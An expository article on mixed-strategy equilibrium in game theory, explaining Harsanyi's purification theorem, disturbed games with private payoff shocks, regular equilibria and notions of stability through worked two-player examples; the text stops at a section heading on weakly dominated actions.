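# Random payoff shocks and mixed-strategy equilibrium: Harsanyi's disturbed games, quantal response equilibrium, and what they leave unsolved

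## Mixed-strategy equilibrium and the ways it can be called unstable

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result also depends on what the others do. Its central concept is the Nash equilibrium, a profile of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only his or her own. In many games the only Nash equilibrium is mixed, meaning that players choose at random with exact probabilities. Each player is indifferent among the actions that he or she randomizes over, and so has no incentive to keep to the prescribed probabilities. In 1973 the economist John Harsanyi proposed to solve this problem by assuming that real payoffs contain small private disturbances that break the ties. Some twenty years later, other economists used much the same device, with noise that does not shrink to zero, to describe how people actually play.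 Their model is called quantal response equilibrium.

### Games, payoffs and best responses

A game consists of a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. The players choose at the same time and cannot make binding agreements. In the *pennies game*, Row chooses Up or Down and Column chooses Left or Right. Row's payoff comes first in each cell:

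| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 4, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Down** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Row wants to land on Up-Left or Down-Right and Column wants to avoid both, as in the children's game of matching pennies, except that one of Row's wins is worth four times the other. In the *coordination game* the players' interests agree:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

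The payoffs need not be money. They are numbers that represent a player's attitude to risk. Between two uncertain prospects, the player prefers the one with the higher expected payoff, which is the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. The 4 in the first table, for example, means that Row likes a payoff of 1 for certain exactly as much as a one-in-four chance of 4 and a payoff of 0 otherwise. *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium* (Osborne 2004) notes that two tables that rank the outcomes identically can therefore describe different games. It also cites experiments with hypothetical choices over millions of dollars, in which a significant fraction of subjects express preferences that no such numbers can represent. Most of game theory still assumes that players' preferences can be represented this way, and the theory of mixed equilibrium relies heavily on that assumption.

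A *mixed strategy* is a probability distribution over a player's actions, and a *pure strategy* is the special case that puts probability 1 on a single action. A *best response* is a strategy that maximizes a player's expected payoff given the others' strategies. A strategy profile s is a Nash equilibrium if every player's strategy is a best response to the others'. In the notation of van Damme's *Strategic equilibrium* (2002), this means that uᵢ(s) ≥ uᵢ(s₋ᵢ, s′ᵢ) for every player i and every alternative strategy s′ᵢ, where uᵢ is player i's expected payoff and s₋ᵢ is the other players' strategies.

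John Nash proved around 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players can use mixed strategies. Van Damme reports Dresher's calculation that a large game with randomly drawn payoffs has a pure-strategy equilibrium with probability 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. A theorist who rejected mixed equilibria would have no equilibrium to study in the remaining 37% or so of such games.

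### Solving the two games

The pennies game has no pure equilibrium, because at every outcome one player would rather switch. At Up-Left, Column prefers Right. At Up-Right, Row prefers Down. At Down-Right, Column prefers Left, and at Down-Left, Row prefers Up.

One can find a mixed equilibrium by using the fact, proved in *Lecture 14* (Osborne and Rubinstein 2001), that every action a player uses with positive probability must itself be a best response. The expected payoff of a mixture is the weighted average of its actions' expected payoffs, so if one action had a lower expected payoff than another, the player could do better by moving probability to the better action. All the actions in an equilibrium mix therefore have the same expected payoff.

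Let p be the probability of Up and q the probability of Left. Up earns Row 4q and Down earns 1 − q, which are equal only when q = 1/5. Left earns Column 1 − p and Right earns p, which are equal only when p = 1/2. No equilibrium has only one player mixing, because each pure strategy has a single best response. So the game has exactly one equilibrium, in which Row plays Up with probability 1/2 and Column plays Left with probability 1/5. Row's expected payoff is 4/5 and Column's is 1/2.

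Each player's equilibrium probability depends on the other player's payoffs. If we replace the 4 in the table with another positive number x, the same calculation gives q = 1/(1 + x), while p stays at 1/2. With x = 1, both players mix evenly. Raising x to 4 would make Up more attractive to Row if Column kept mixing evenly. In equilibrium, however, Column plays Left a fifth of the time instead of half, which is just enough to keep Row indifferent, and Row plays Up no more often than before.

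The coordination game has three equilibria. Both players choose A in one and B in another, and in either case a player who switches alone gets 0. In the third, both players mix. If the other player chooses B with probability π, A earns 2(1 − π) and B earns π, which are equal at π = 2/3. The game is symmetric, so both players choose B with probability 2/3. This mix is also odd, since the players choose the inferior action more often. They do so because B is as good as A only when the other player is likely to choose B. Each player expects 2/3, which is less than either pure equilibrium gives.

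### Two complaints

One complaint about mixed-strategy equilibrium is that people do not seem to randomize, and usually give reasons for what they do. Osborne and Rubinstein grant some exceptions: poker players bluff at random, governments audit taxpayers at random, and some shops offer random discounts. But they doubt that mixed equilibrium captures the motive even in these cases. A tax authority randomizes to influence taxpayers. It wants them to know its policy, and it is not indifferent between auditing often and auditing seldom. Osborne and Rubinstein also suggest that a child playing matching pennies is mostly trying to guess what the other child will do, or to mislead them.

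The other complaint is about the proportions, and it applies even if people can randomize perfectly. Suppose Row is sure that Column plays Left one time in five. Up and Down then each earn Row 4/5, as does every mixture of the two, so Row does equally well playing Up nine times in ten or half the time. But if Row played Up nine times in ten, Column's best response would be to play Right every time, and the players would no longer be in equilibrium. The equilibrium requires Row to play Up exactly half the time only because this keeps Column indifferent, and Row has no stake in Column's indifference when choosing.

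One can answer the first complaint without answering the second. Osborne notes that a mixed equilibrium also describes large populations in which nobody randomizes. Half the people who take Row's part always play Up, the other half always play Down, and chance enters only through who meets whom. But this leaves the fractions unexplained, and Gilboa and Matsui (1991) object on that ground in *Social Stability and Equilibrium*. They argue that even if everyone is perfectly rational and the population is at the equilibrium, there is no compelling reason to believe it will stay there, since everyone can keep choosing optimally while the overall pattern drifts away.

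### Three meanings of "unstable"

People often sum up the complaint about proportions by calling mixed equilibria unstable. McLennan (2016) observes in *The Index +1 Principle* that instability has a clear meaning in physics because the theory specifies a process of adjustment. A game does not specify such a process, and people use "unstable" in at least three different senses. The mixed equilibria of the two games above differ in which of these senses apply to them.

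*No strict incentive to stay.* An equilibrium is strict if each player's strategy is their only best response, so a player who deviates alone gets a lower payoff. Van Damme notes that strict equilibria must be pure. Every mixed equilibrium is therefore unstable in the sense Harsanyi had in mind, because at least one player can deviate without lowering their payoff.

*Drift after a small displacement.* A mixed equilibrium is unstable in this sense if the players' reactions to a small displacement don't bring play back to it. Suppose a large population plays the coordination game, and the share choosing B is 0.65 instead of the equilibrium 2/3. Then A earns 0.70 and B earns 0.65, so people move to A, which lowers the share of B and makes A better still. If the share starts at 0.68 instead, B earns 0.68 and A earns 0.64, so people move to B. Gilboa and Matsui conclude that the mixed equilibrium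 in a coordination game of this type is unlikely to sustain itself.

In the pennies game, by contrast, play circles the equilibrium instead of diverging from it. If Row plays Up a little too often, Column moves towards Right. Once Left falls below 1/5, Row switches to Down, and Column then returns to Left. In Gilboa and Matsui's model, small fractions of the population gradually switch to best responses and perceive the current state slightly inaccurately. The mixed equilibrium of ordinary matching pennies counts as stable in that model, although it is not strict.

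The contrast does not depend on that particular model. McLennan uses the fixed point index, which gives each equilibrium of a typical game a sign of +1 or −1, with the signs always summing to +1. An equilibrium must have sign +1 if it is stable under some process in which players never shift in a direction that lowers their expected payoff, and stay put at the Nash equilibria and nowhere else. Both pure equilibria of the coordination game are stable in this way, so each has sign +1. The mixed one must then have sign −1, so no such process can make it stable. The only equilibrium of the pennies game must have sign +1, which permits stability but does not guarantee it. Whether people who learn from experience would settle there depends on how they learn.

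*Disappearance when payoffs change.* The last kind of instability concerns the payoffs the analyst assigns rather than the players' behavior. An equilibrium is *essential* if every slight perturbation of the game has an equilibrium close to it. *Essential equilibria in normal-form games* (Carbonell-Nicolau, 2010) uses this definition, and *Computational Game Theory* (Dán, 2025) credits the notion to a 1962 paper by Wu and Jiang. The property matters in practice because, as *Nash Equilibria in Perturbation-Stable Games* (Balcan and Braverman, 2017) notes at the outset, the game under analysis is often only an approximation to the one people are playing.

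Both running examples pass this test. Changing the 4 in the pennies game to 4.1 moves the probability of Left from 0.200 to 0.196, and changing the 2s in the coordination game to 2.1 moves the probability of B from 0.667 to 0.677. An equilibrium can fail the test if the coordination game's payoff from both choosing B is c instead of 1. Each player then chooses B with probability 2/(2 + c) in the mixed equilibrium. As c falls to 0, this probability rises to 1, and the mixed equilibrium merges with the pure one where both choose B. At c = 0, that pure equilibrium still exists, but only because a player who switches alone gets 0 either way. If c is even slightly negative, A is the better action whatever the other player does, so neither the mixed equilibrium nor the one where both choose B exists.

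### Payoff shocks and trembles

Harsanyi's repair uses the *game of incomplete information*, which he had analysed a few years earlier in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by “Bayesian” Players*. In such a game, players are uncertain about features of the game, such as one another's payoffs, and assign probabilities to the possibilities. A player may know his or her own payoffs while the others do not. A strategy is a rule that assigns an action to each thing the player might privately know, and in equilibrium each action the rule assigns is a best response.

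Suppose, for instance, that Row has the payoffs of the coordination game but does not know Column's payoffs. With probability 1/2 Column is friendly and has the same payoffs as Row. With probability 1/2 he is unfriendly and gets 1 if their choices differ and 0 if they match. There is an equilibrium in which Row chooses A, a friendly Column chooses A and an unfriendly Column chooses B. Even though Row thinks Column is equally likely to choose A or B, she strictly prefers A, which gives her an expected payoff of 1, to B, which gives her 1/2. Each type of Column also strictly prefers his own choice.

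A *payoff shock* is a small random amount added to a payoff and seen only by the player who receives it. It supplies the strict incentive that a mixed equilibrium lacks, because nearly every value of the shock makes the player prefer one action. Shocks do not prevent drift. If small shocks are added to the coordination game, a population near the mixed equilibrium will still move towards A or B. And because shocks are themselves slight changes in payoffs, the method works only for equilibria that survive such changes.

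Payoff shocks are easy to confuse with the *trembles* that Reinhard Selten introduced in 1975, in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*. Selten was addressing a different problem. In games with several stages, a Nash equilibrium can prescribe senseless behaviour at points that play never reaches, such as a threat that nobody would carry out. To rule this out, he supposed that a player's hand may slip, so that every action occurs with at least some tiny probability. An equilibrium is *trembling-hand perfect* if some sequence of profiles, each giving every action positive probability, converges to it, and each player's equilibrium strategy is a best response to the others' strategies in every profile of the sequence. In the coordination game with c = 0, both choosing B is not trembling-hand perfect, because A is strictly better if the other player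 has any chance of slipping to A.

Van Damme (1991), in *Refinements of Nash equilibrium*, explains that trembles drop the assumption that players are perfectly rational, while payoff shocks drop the assumption that the model fully describes the situation. A player who trembles means to choose Up but chooses Down by accident, whereas a player with a payoff shock chooses Down because it is slightly better that day.

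This difference is decisive for the puzzle about mixed equilibria. In the pennies game, every action already has positive probability in equilibrium, so the constant sequence that repeats the equilibrium satisfies Selten's definition. If each player must use each action at least one time in a hundred, the equilibrium is still 1/2 and 1/5, and Row and Column are as indifferent as before.

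## Harsanyi's disturbed games: how private payoff shocks break ties

A disturbed game is an ordinary game with payoff shocks added. Van Damme (1983), in *Incomplete Information*, describes it as a game in which players know their own payoffs exactly but their opponents' only imprecisely. He considers this more realistic than assuming that everyone knows all the payoffs exactly. In the pennies game, Row might feel slightly more like playing Up today than she did yesterday. Row knows this, but Column knows only how strong such inclinations tend to be and how often they occur.

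### The rules

In his later survey, van Damme lays out the game in four steps. Chance draws the shocks. Each player learns his or her own shocks and nobody else's. The players choose their actions simultaneously and independently. Player i then receives

uᵢ(a) + εxᵢ(a),

where a is the combination of actions that the players chose, uᵢ(a) is player i's payoff in the original game, xᵢ(a) is player i's shock at that combination, and ε is the shock size. Everyone knows ε. If it is small, every payoff is close to its value in the original game.

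The players also know the probability distributions of the shocks. Harsanyi had already made this assumption in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by “Bayesian” Players, I–III*. There, a lottery settles whatever the players are uncertain about, and each player learns only part of the result. But they all know the odds, so a player who knows an opponent's rule for choosing can work out how likely the opponent is to choose each action.

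Van Damme assumes that one player's shocks are statistically independent of another's, so Row assigns the same probabilities to Column's actions whatever her own shocks are. Correlated shocks can give very different results, which a later section discusses. Van Damme also assumes that the shocks have a continuous distribution with positive density near zero, and this assumption removes the ties.

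In this general version, a player can have a different shock for every combination of actions. Bhaskar and Stinchcombe (2024), in *Extensive Games with Randomly Disturbed Payoffs*, extend this to games with several stages by putting a shock at every possible ending. The examples below use a simpler version, in which each of a player's two actions has its own shock, which is the same whatever the opponent does. Only the difference between the two shocks then affects the player's choice.

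### Why ties disappear

Suppose Row expects Column to play Left with probability q. In the original game Up earns her 4q and Down earns 1 − q, so Up is ahead by 5q − 1. Let r be Row's shock to Up minus her shock to Down. In the disturbed game Up is ahead by 5q − 1 + εr, and she prefers it whenever

r > (1 − 5q)/ε.

This is a *threshold strategy*, in which Row plays Up if her shock difference r is above a cutoff and Down if it is below. She is indifferent only if r equals the cutoff, and under a continuous distribution any single number has probability zero. For example, if r is uniform on [−1, 1] and the cutoff is inside that range, r falls within 0.001 of the cutoff with probability 0.001, and within a millionth of it with probability one in a million.

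A *type* is a player together with one particular draw of private information. Almost every type of Row has exactly one best action. The same is true in games with more actions, because only finitely many pairs of actions could tie. Van Damme points out that it does not matter what the types with a tie do, because they are indifferent between their best actions and their opponents give ties probability zero.

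Shocks that take only a few values would not be enough. Suppose a fair coin set each player's shock difference to +1 or −1. Column would then have two types, and if neither randomized, the probability of Left could only be 0, 1/2 or 1. With small ε, none of these is possible in an equilibrium of the pennies game, because Row is close to indifferent only when Left comes up about a fifth of the time. Some type of Column would have to randomize, and the original puzzle would remain. With a continuous shock, the cutoff can divide the types in any proportion.

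### The pennies game with shocks

Let k be Column's shock to Left minus his shock to Right, and let r and k be independent and uniform on [−1, 1]. For example, each player could have a uniform shock on one action and none on the other.

If Row plays Up with probability p, Left earns Column 1 − p before shocks and Right earns p. He therefore plays Left when 1 − 2p + εk > 0, which means that his cutoff is (2p − 1)/ε. A uniform variable on [−1, 1] exceeds a cutoff t in that range with probability (1 − t)/2, so the two threshold strategies produce these probabilities of Up and Left:

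p = 1/2 + (5q − 1)/(2ε)

q = 1/2 − (2p − 1)/(2ε)

In equilibrium both equations hold at once. The first says that 2p − 1 = (5q − 1)/ε. Substituting this into the second and multiplying by 2ε² gives 2ε²q = ε² − (5q − 1), and so

q = (1 + ε²)/(5 + 2ε²)

p = 1/2 + 3ε/(2(5 + 2ε²)).

Row's cutoff is −3ε/(5 + 2ε²) and Column's is 3/(5 + 2ε²). Both lie between −1 and 1 for every positive ε, as the calculation requires. This equilibrium is unique because Row's probability of playing Up never falls as Left becomes more likely, while Column's probability of playing Left never rises as Up becomes more likely, so the two response curves can cross only once.

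| Shock size ε | Row's cutoff | Probability of Up | Column's cutoff | Probability of Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.429 | 0.714 | 0.429 | 0.286 |
| 0.5 | −0.273 | 0.636 | 0.545 | 0.227 |
| 0.1 | −0.060 | 0.530 | 0.598 | 0.201 |
| 0.01 | −0.006 | 0.503 | 0.600 | 0.200 |
| Limit as ε → 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 3/5 | 1/5 |

The limit is the mixed equilibrium of the original game, although no type of either player randomizes at any positive ε.

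The probability of Left converges much faster than the probability of Up. For small ε, the first is off by about 3ε²/25 and the second by about 3ε/10. Column's shocks favor Left half the time, but in equilibrium he plays it only about a fifth of the time. Right must therefore have a higher expected payoff before shocks, which happens only if Row plays Up a little more than half the time. At ε = 0.1 she plays it 53% of the time, which puts Right ahead by 0.06. Column's shocks are worth between −0.1 and 0.1, so only the fifth of his types who lean most strongly to Left still choose it. Row needs almost no difference in expected payoffs, because her shocks already split her types about evenly. As the shocks shrink, the advantage Column needs for Right shrinks too, so p returns to 1/2.

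With large shocks, Row's own payoffs affect how often she plays Up. At ε = 1, changing the 4 to a 1 would lower the probability of Up from 0.714 to 1/2, whereas in the original game it has no effect. Harsanyi studied the limit as the shocks vanish, but quantal response equilibrium keeps the noise positive, so it predicts such effects.

The limit does not depend on the uniform distribution, which only makes the algebra easier. A type exactly at the cutoff has a shock that cancels the difference in ordinary payoffs, so 5q − 1 equals −ε times Row's cutoff, and 2p − 1 equals ε times Column's. As ε goes to zero and the cutoffs stay bounded, both differences must vanish, which leaves q = 1/5 and p = 1/2. The distribution affects only the values the cutoffs approach. If k had a standard normal distribution, Column's cutoff would tend to about 0.84 instead of 0.6, because a standard normal variable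 exceeds 0.84 about one time in five.

### The coordination game with shocks

The original coordination game has three equilibria, and the disturbed game has three as well if the shocks are small. Suppose each player expects the other to choose B with probability π. Before shocks, A earns 2(1 − π) and B earns π, so A is ahead by 2 − 3π. Let d be a player's shock to A minus the shock to B, again independent across players and uniform on [−1, 1]. The player chooses A when d is above (3π − 2)/ε and B when it is below. If both players use this cutoff and it lies within the range of the shocks, the probability of B satisfies

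π = 1/2 + (3π − 2)/(2ε),

which gives

π = (2 − ε)/(3 − 2ε).

This is 0.75 at ε = 0.5, 0.679 at ε = 0.1 and 0.668 at ε = 0.01, and tends to the original 2/3. The cutoff is 1/(3 − 2ε), which tends to 1/3, so in the limit a player chooses A only if the shocks favor it by more than a third of the largest possible amount. A player whose shocks favor A by less still chooses B, because the other player is slightly more likely to choose B than in the original equilibrium.

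The two pure equilibria remain equilibria alongside this one. Before shocks, A is ahead by 2 if the other player always chooses A, and B is ahead by 1 if the other player always chooses B, so shocks smaller than these leads cannot change the better choice. At ε = 1 the interior solution reaches π = 1 and merges with the equilibrium in which everyone chooses B. With somewhat larger shocks, only the equilibrium at A is left, so the requirement that shocks be small matters here. With an unbounded distribution, such as the normal, a few types would always have shocks extreme enough to make them choose the other action. The outer solutions would then be close to 0 and 1, and would converge to those values as the shocks shrink to zero.

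Nearly every type has a strict incentive in all three equilibria, but a small change in expectations can still move play away from the middle one. At ε = 0.1, if each player came to expect B with probability 0.70 instead of 0.679, B's expected payoff would be 0.1 higher than the alternative's before shocks. No shock can outweigh that difference, so practically every type would choose B.

Osborne (2018), in *ECO2030*, applies the same method to a game in which two people want to go to a concert together but prefer different ones. If they go to different concerts, both get 0. If they go together, the first gets 2 at Bach and 1 at Stravinsky, and the second gets 1 at Bach and 2 at Stravinsky. In the mixed equilibrium, each chooses his or her favorite with probability 2/3. Osborne gives each person a private "mood", uniform on [−1, 1] and scaled by a number σ between 0 and 1, which raises or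 lowers the payoff from choosing Bach. In the equilibrium that corresponds to the mixed one, the first person chooses Bach if the mood is above −1/(3 + 2σ), and the second if it is above 1/(3 + 2σ). As σ goes to 0, these cutoffs tend to −1/3 and 1/3, so the probabilities of choosing Bach tend to 2/3 and 1/3. Here too, the equilibria in which both always choose Bach or both always choose Stravinsky remain.

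### What the player knows and what others see

If Column draws k = 0.8 in the pennies game at ε = 0.1, his shocks add 0.08 to Left's payoff relative to Right's. Right is ahead by 0.06 before shocks, so he prefers Left by 0.02 and plays it. If he draws k = 0.3 instead, he prefers Right by 0.03 and plays Right. In both cases he strictly prefers one action, so he does not need to randomize.

Row knows Column's rule but cannot see k, so she knows only that he plays Left with a probability of about 0.201. An analyst who watched many Columns, or one Column with a fresh shock each round, would see Left in about a fifth of the rounds. The analyst could not tell from that record whether Column was responding to his private shocks or choosing at random.

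Van Damme therefore interprets a player's mixed strategy as the opponents' uncertainty about what that player will do. A player can follow a deterministic rule and still be unpredictable, because the rule depends on payoff shocks that the opponents can assess only in terms of probability. A set of such rules generates a list of probabilities, which he calls a *vector of beliefs*. A player's opponents all hold the same belief about that player, since none of them has seen the player's shocks.

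In van Damme's example, two players each choose to be tough or weak. A weak player gets a safe amount between 0 and 1, whatever the other does. A tough player gets 1 against a weak opponent and 0 against a tough one. If both safe amounts are 0.4, each player is tough with probability 0.6 in the mixed equilibrium. Van Damme then lets each player's safe amount vary slightly and privately. A player is now tough when the safe amount is a little low and weak when it is a little high. The opponent cannot observe the amount, so the player's choice looks random to them.

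The incentives in these equilibria are strict but weak. In the pennies game at ε = 0.1, a Column type loses at most 0.16 by choosing the wrong action, and this maximum applies to the type whose shocks most favor Right. Types near the cutoff lose almost nothing, and all these losses shrink to zero as the shocks do.

In a summary that Osborne quotes, Harsanyi writes that players "may make no deliberate effort" to use their actions in the equilibrium proportions, but that the fluctuations in their payoffs lead them to do so approximately. He concludes that most mixed equilibria have "full stability", meaning that they are limits of equilibria like the ones above, and he proves this for almost all games.

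Harsanyi gave special thanks to Selten, who suggested the first of his theorems and discussed the work with him at length.

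## The purification theorem: what it states and why it holds

In the pennies game and the coordination game, every equilibrium is a limit of equilibria in which almost nobody is indifferent. Harsanyi's 1973 theorem extends this to every finite game in which the players choose once and simultaneously, provided the equilibrium meets a condition called regularity. Economists now usually quote the version in *A short proof of Harsanyi's purification theorem* (Govindan, Reny and Robson 2003).

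### The statement

Let μᵢ be the probability distribution of player i's list of shocks, which has one shock for each combination of actions. The theorem does not use a separate shock size ε. It considers a sequence of distributions for each player instead, and it has four conditions:

- *Independence.* One player's shocks carry no information about another's. The different shocks of a single player may be correlated.
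- *No ties.* Whatever mixed strategies the others use, there is probability zero that two of player i's actions have exactly the same expected payoff once the shocks are included.
- *Vanishing shocks.* Along the sequence, each μᵢ converges to certainty that all the shocks are zero. The probability of a shock larger than 0.01, or than any other positive number, therefore tends to zero.
- *Regularity.* The equilibrium α of the original game is regular, in the sense defined below.

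Under these conditions, for any δ > 0, every disturbed game far enough along the sequence has a pure-strategy equilibrium in which each combination of actions has a probability within δ of its probability under α.

The no-tie condition rules out the coin-flip shocks of the previous section. If Column's shock difference is +ε or −ε with equal probability, then Left and Right tie for half his types when Row plays Up with probability (1 + ε)/2. Any distribution with a density over the whole list of shocks satisfies the condition. The simpler shocks in the examples also satisfy it, although they depend only on a player's own action and so have no such density. The theorem does not require the shocks to be symmetric, have mean zero or be bounded.

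### Purity and approach

The theorem combines two results that need different assumptions. One is that a single disturbed game has an equilibrium and that all its equilibria are essentially pure and strict, meaning that any exceptions are confined to a set of types with probability zero. This result requires independence and the no-tie condition, but it doesn't require regularity or small shocks.

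The argument starts from a guess p about how likely every player is to choose each action. Almost every type then has a single best action, so the types' best actions produce a new list of probabilities, b(p). A slight change in the guess alters the best action only for the few types that were close to a tie, so b(p) also changes only slightly. By Brouwer's fixed point theorem, a continuous rule of this kind must leave at least one list of probabilities unchanged. At that list, every type responds optimally to probabilities that the types themselves generate, so it is an equilibrium. The same construction with pure strategies fails in the original pennies game, because Row's best action jumps from Down to Up as the probability of Left passes 1/5.

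The other result concerns the limits of these equilibria as the shocks vanish. Every such limit is a Nash equilibrium of the original game. If an action is worse than another by 0.1 in the limit, only types with shocks of about that size still choose it, and the probability of such types tends to zero. By the theorem, every regular equilibrium of the original game is also such a limit, whatever the sequence of vanishing shocks. The same sequence therefore works for all the regular equilibria of a game, as the uniform shocks did for the three equilibria of the coordination game.

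### Regular equilibria

In a companion paper to the purification article, Harsanyi, in *Oddness of the Number of Equilibrium Points*, writes the conditions for equilibrium as a system of equations. Number each player's actions so that the player uses action 1 with positive probability. Let p₁ and pₖ be the probabilities of actions 1 and k, and let U(1) and U(k) be their expected payoffs given what the others do. Then for each player and each action k other than the first,

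p₁ pₖ [U(k) − U(1)] = 0,

and each player's probabilities add up to 1. The equation holds if action k is exactly as good as action 1, or if the player never uses it. Every equilibrium solves the system, but so do some profiles that are not equilibria, since any combination of pure strategies makes all the products zero. To be an equilibrium, a solution must also leave no unused action with a higher payoff than the ones in use.

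The Jacobian matrix of this system lists how fast the left side of each equation changes as each probability changes. Its determinant is zero exactly when the probabilities can move in some direction without changing any of the left sides, to a first approximation. An equilibrium is *regular* if the determinant is not zero there, and a game is regular if all its equilibria are.

In the pennies game, with p the probability of Up and q the probability of Left, the system reduces to two equations, up to signs that do not matter:

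p(1 − p)(5q − 1) = 0

q(1 − q)(1 − 2p) = 0

At the equilibrium, p = 1/2 and q = 1/5. The left side of the first equation then has derivative 0 with respect to p and 5p(1 − p) = 5/4 with respect to q. The left side of the second has derivative −2q(1 − q) = −8/25 with respect to p and 0 with respect to q. The Jacobian determinant is 0 × 0 − (5/4)(−8/25) = 2/5, which is nonzero, so the equilibrium is regular.

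The same calculation for the coordination game gives the other rows of the table. In the last row, both players get c = 0 instead of 1 when both choose B.

| Game | Equilibrium | Determinant |
|---|---|---|
| Pennies | Up with probability 1/2, Left with 1/5 | 2/5 |
| Coordination | Both choose A | 4 |
| Coordination | Both choose B | 1 |
| Coordination | Each chooses B with probability 2/3 | −4/9 |
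| Coordination, c = 0 | Both choose B | 0 |

The signs match McLennan's index. A regular equilibrium need not be stable against drift. For example, the mixed equilibrium of the coordination game is regular, but a population would move away from it.

At a pure equilibrium of a game with two actions per player, the determinant is the product of each player's loss from switching alone. Each player loses 2 by leaving A and c by leaving B, so the determinant is 4 at the first equilibrium and c² at the second. A pure equilibrium is therefore regular exactly when it is strict. More generally, an equilibrium is irregular whenever some unused action is as good as the ones in use, because that action's row of the matrix is then all zeros.

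### Why a nearby equilibrium survives

An equation in one unknown shows why the determinant matters. The function x crosses zero at x = 0, and if we add 0.01 to it, it still crosses zero, at −0.01. The function x² only touches zero at x = 0. If we add 0.01, it has no zero, and if we subtract 0.01, it has two. The functions behave differently because x has a non-zero slope at the solution and x² does not. In a system of several equations, the corresponding condition is that the Jacobian determinant is non-zero at the solution.

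Shocks have a similar effect on the equations of a game. In the pennies game, a type at the cutoff is indifferent, so the uniform shocks of the previous section turn the two indifference conditions into

5q − 1 = ε(2p − 1)

2p − 1 = ε(1 − 2q).

When ε = 0, these are the horizontal line q = 1/5 and the vertical line p = 1/2 on a graph with p on the horizontal axis and q on the vertical axis. The shocks tilt both lines slightly, which moves the crossing point but cannot eliminate it.

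This does not depend on the exact formulas. The square with p between 0.4 and 0.6 and q between 0.1 and 0.3 surrounds the equilibrium. Across it, 2p − 1 rises from −0.2 on the left edge to 0.2 on the right, and 5q − 1 rises from −0.5 on the bottom edge to 0.5 on the top. The terms on the right of the two equations are at most ε in absolute value inside the square. If ε is below 0.2, then 2p − 1 is smaller than the term it must equal on the left edge and larger on the right edge, and the same is true of 5q − 1 on the bottom and top edges. A two-dimensional version of the intermediate value theorem then guarantees a point inside the square where both equations hold, so the disturbed game has an equilibrium within 0.1 of the original in both probabilities. A smaller square gives a closer equilibrium but requires smaller shocks.

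The argument requires only that the shock terms be small, so the theorem covers every sequence of vanishing shocks. It also works when the shocks have no upper bound. Inside the square, all the probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, so the cutoffs that produce them stay bounded, and multiplying them by a small ε gives a small number. With more than two actions, the small payoff differences that split a player's types in the required proportions replace the cutoff. By regularity, an action unused in equilibrium is strictly worse, so only the few types with large shocks choose it. A non-zero determinant makes it possible to draw a suitable box around the equilibrium in a game of any size.

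Govindan and colleagues gave a much shorter proof, in a six-page article compared with Harsanyi's twenty-three pages. They also weakened several of Harsanyi's technical conditions, so the no-tie condition is now the only restriction on the shape of a player's shock distribution.

### Why almost all games are regular

Harsanyi proves that almost all finite games are regular, so the theorem's restriction to regular equilibria excludes few games. He treats a game of a given size as a point in a space with one dimension for each payoff. A game with two players and two actions each has eight payoffs, so it is a point in eight-dimensional space. "Almost all" means that the exceptions of each size form a closed set of measure zero. Because the set has measure zero, a game whose payoffs come from any distribution with a density has probability zero of being an exception. The set is also closed, meaning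 that a limit of exceptional games is itself exceptional, so a regular game stays regular if its payoffs change by a small enough amount.

Harsanyi's proof starts with an equilibrium and constructs games that have it. Suppose that both players of a two-by-two game mix between both actions. We can choose the two equilibrium probabilities and six of the eight payoffs freely, and the two indifference conditions then determine the remaining two payoffs. This defines a smooth map from lists of eight numbers to games with eight payoffs. The map's Jacobian determinant is zero exactly where the equilibrium is irregular. By Arthur Sard's 1942 theorem, a smooth map between spaces of equal dimension sends all the points where its determinant is zero to a set of measure zero. On an ordinary graph, this means that the heights at which a smooth curve is level have total length zero, and even a long flat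 stretch contributes only one height.

Each choice of which actions the players use gives one such map. A finite game has finitely many such choices, so the union of the exceptional sets still has measure zero. A separate theorem in the same paper covers games in which an unused action ties with the ones in use. Such a tie imposes one more equation on the payoffs, so these games lie on surfaces with fewer dimensions than the whole space.

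The same paper shows that almost all games have a finite and odd number of equilibria. To prove this, Harsanyi gives each player the payoff (1 − t) times the original expected payoff plus t times the sum of the logarithms of the player's own action probabilities. At t = 1 only the logarithms count, and every player mixes evenly. As t falls to 0, the path of equilibria that begins at this even mixture leads to exactly one equilibrium of the original game, and other paths join the remaining equilibria in pairs. In the coordination game, the path from the even mixture ends where both players choose A. Another path starts at the mixed equilibrium, turns back when t reaches about 0.1, and ends where both choose B. With c = 0, the game has only two equilibria, so it must be one of the exceptions.

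"Almost all" refers to payoffs drawn at random, and *Empirical Equilibrium* (2018) objects that "games of interest are not randomly chosen". Institutions designed to give people particular incentives often produce exact equalities between payoffs. Elections do too, since a voter who cannot change the result may get the same payoff from either vote. Games with several stages produce further equalities, which a later section covers.

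### A game where regularity fails

In the *T/B game*, Row chooses T or B and Column chooses L or R:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **B** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Column gets 1 from L and 0 from R whatever Row does, so he plays L in every equilibrium. Against L, both of Row's actions earn 1, so the game has infinitely many equilibria, one for each mix of T and B.

If p is the probability of T and q the probability of L, the equilibrium equations are

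p(1 − p)(1 − q) = 0

q(1 − q) = 0.

At q = 1, neither left side changes with p, so the determinant is zero for every p. None of the equilibria is regular, so the theorem guarantees nothing about them.

If we add bounded shocks, with ε small enough that Column's shocks are never worth as much as 1, Column still always plays L. Only Row's shocks then separate T from B, so she plays T if her shock difference r, the shock to T minus the shock to B, is positive. The probability of T is therefore the probability that r > 0, which stays the same as the shocks shrink. Row's limiting mix thus depends entirely on the shape of her shock distribution.

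| Distribution of r | Probability of T in the limit |
|---|---|
| Uniform on [−1, 1] | 1/2 |
| Uniform on [−1, 3] | 3/4 |
| Uniform on [−3, 1] | 1/4 |
| Uniform on [0, 1] | 1 |
| Uniform on [−1, 0] | 0 |

Any symmetric distribution leads Row to play each action with probability one half, and so does the logit noise that later sections use. Other distributions can produce any mix. In the pennies game, the limit is the same for every distribution because Row's probability has to keep Column close to indifferent. Column is never close to indifferent in the T/B game, so Row's limiting mix there depends on the distribution.

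### Can shocks purify a weakly dominated action?

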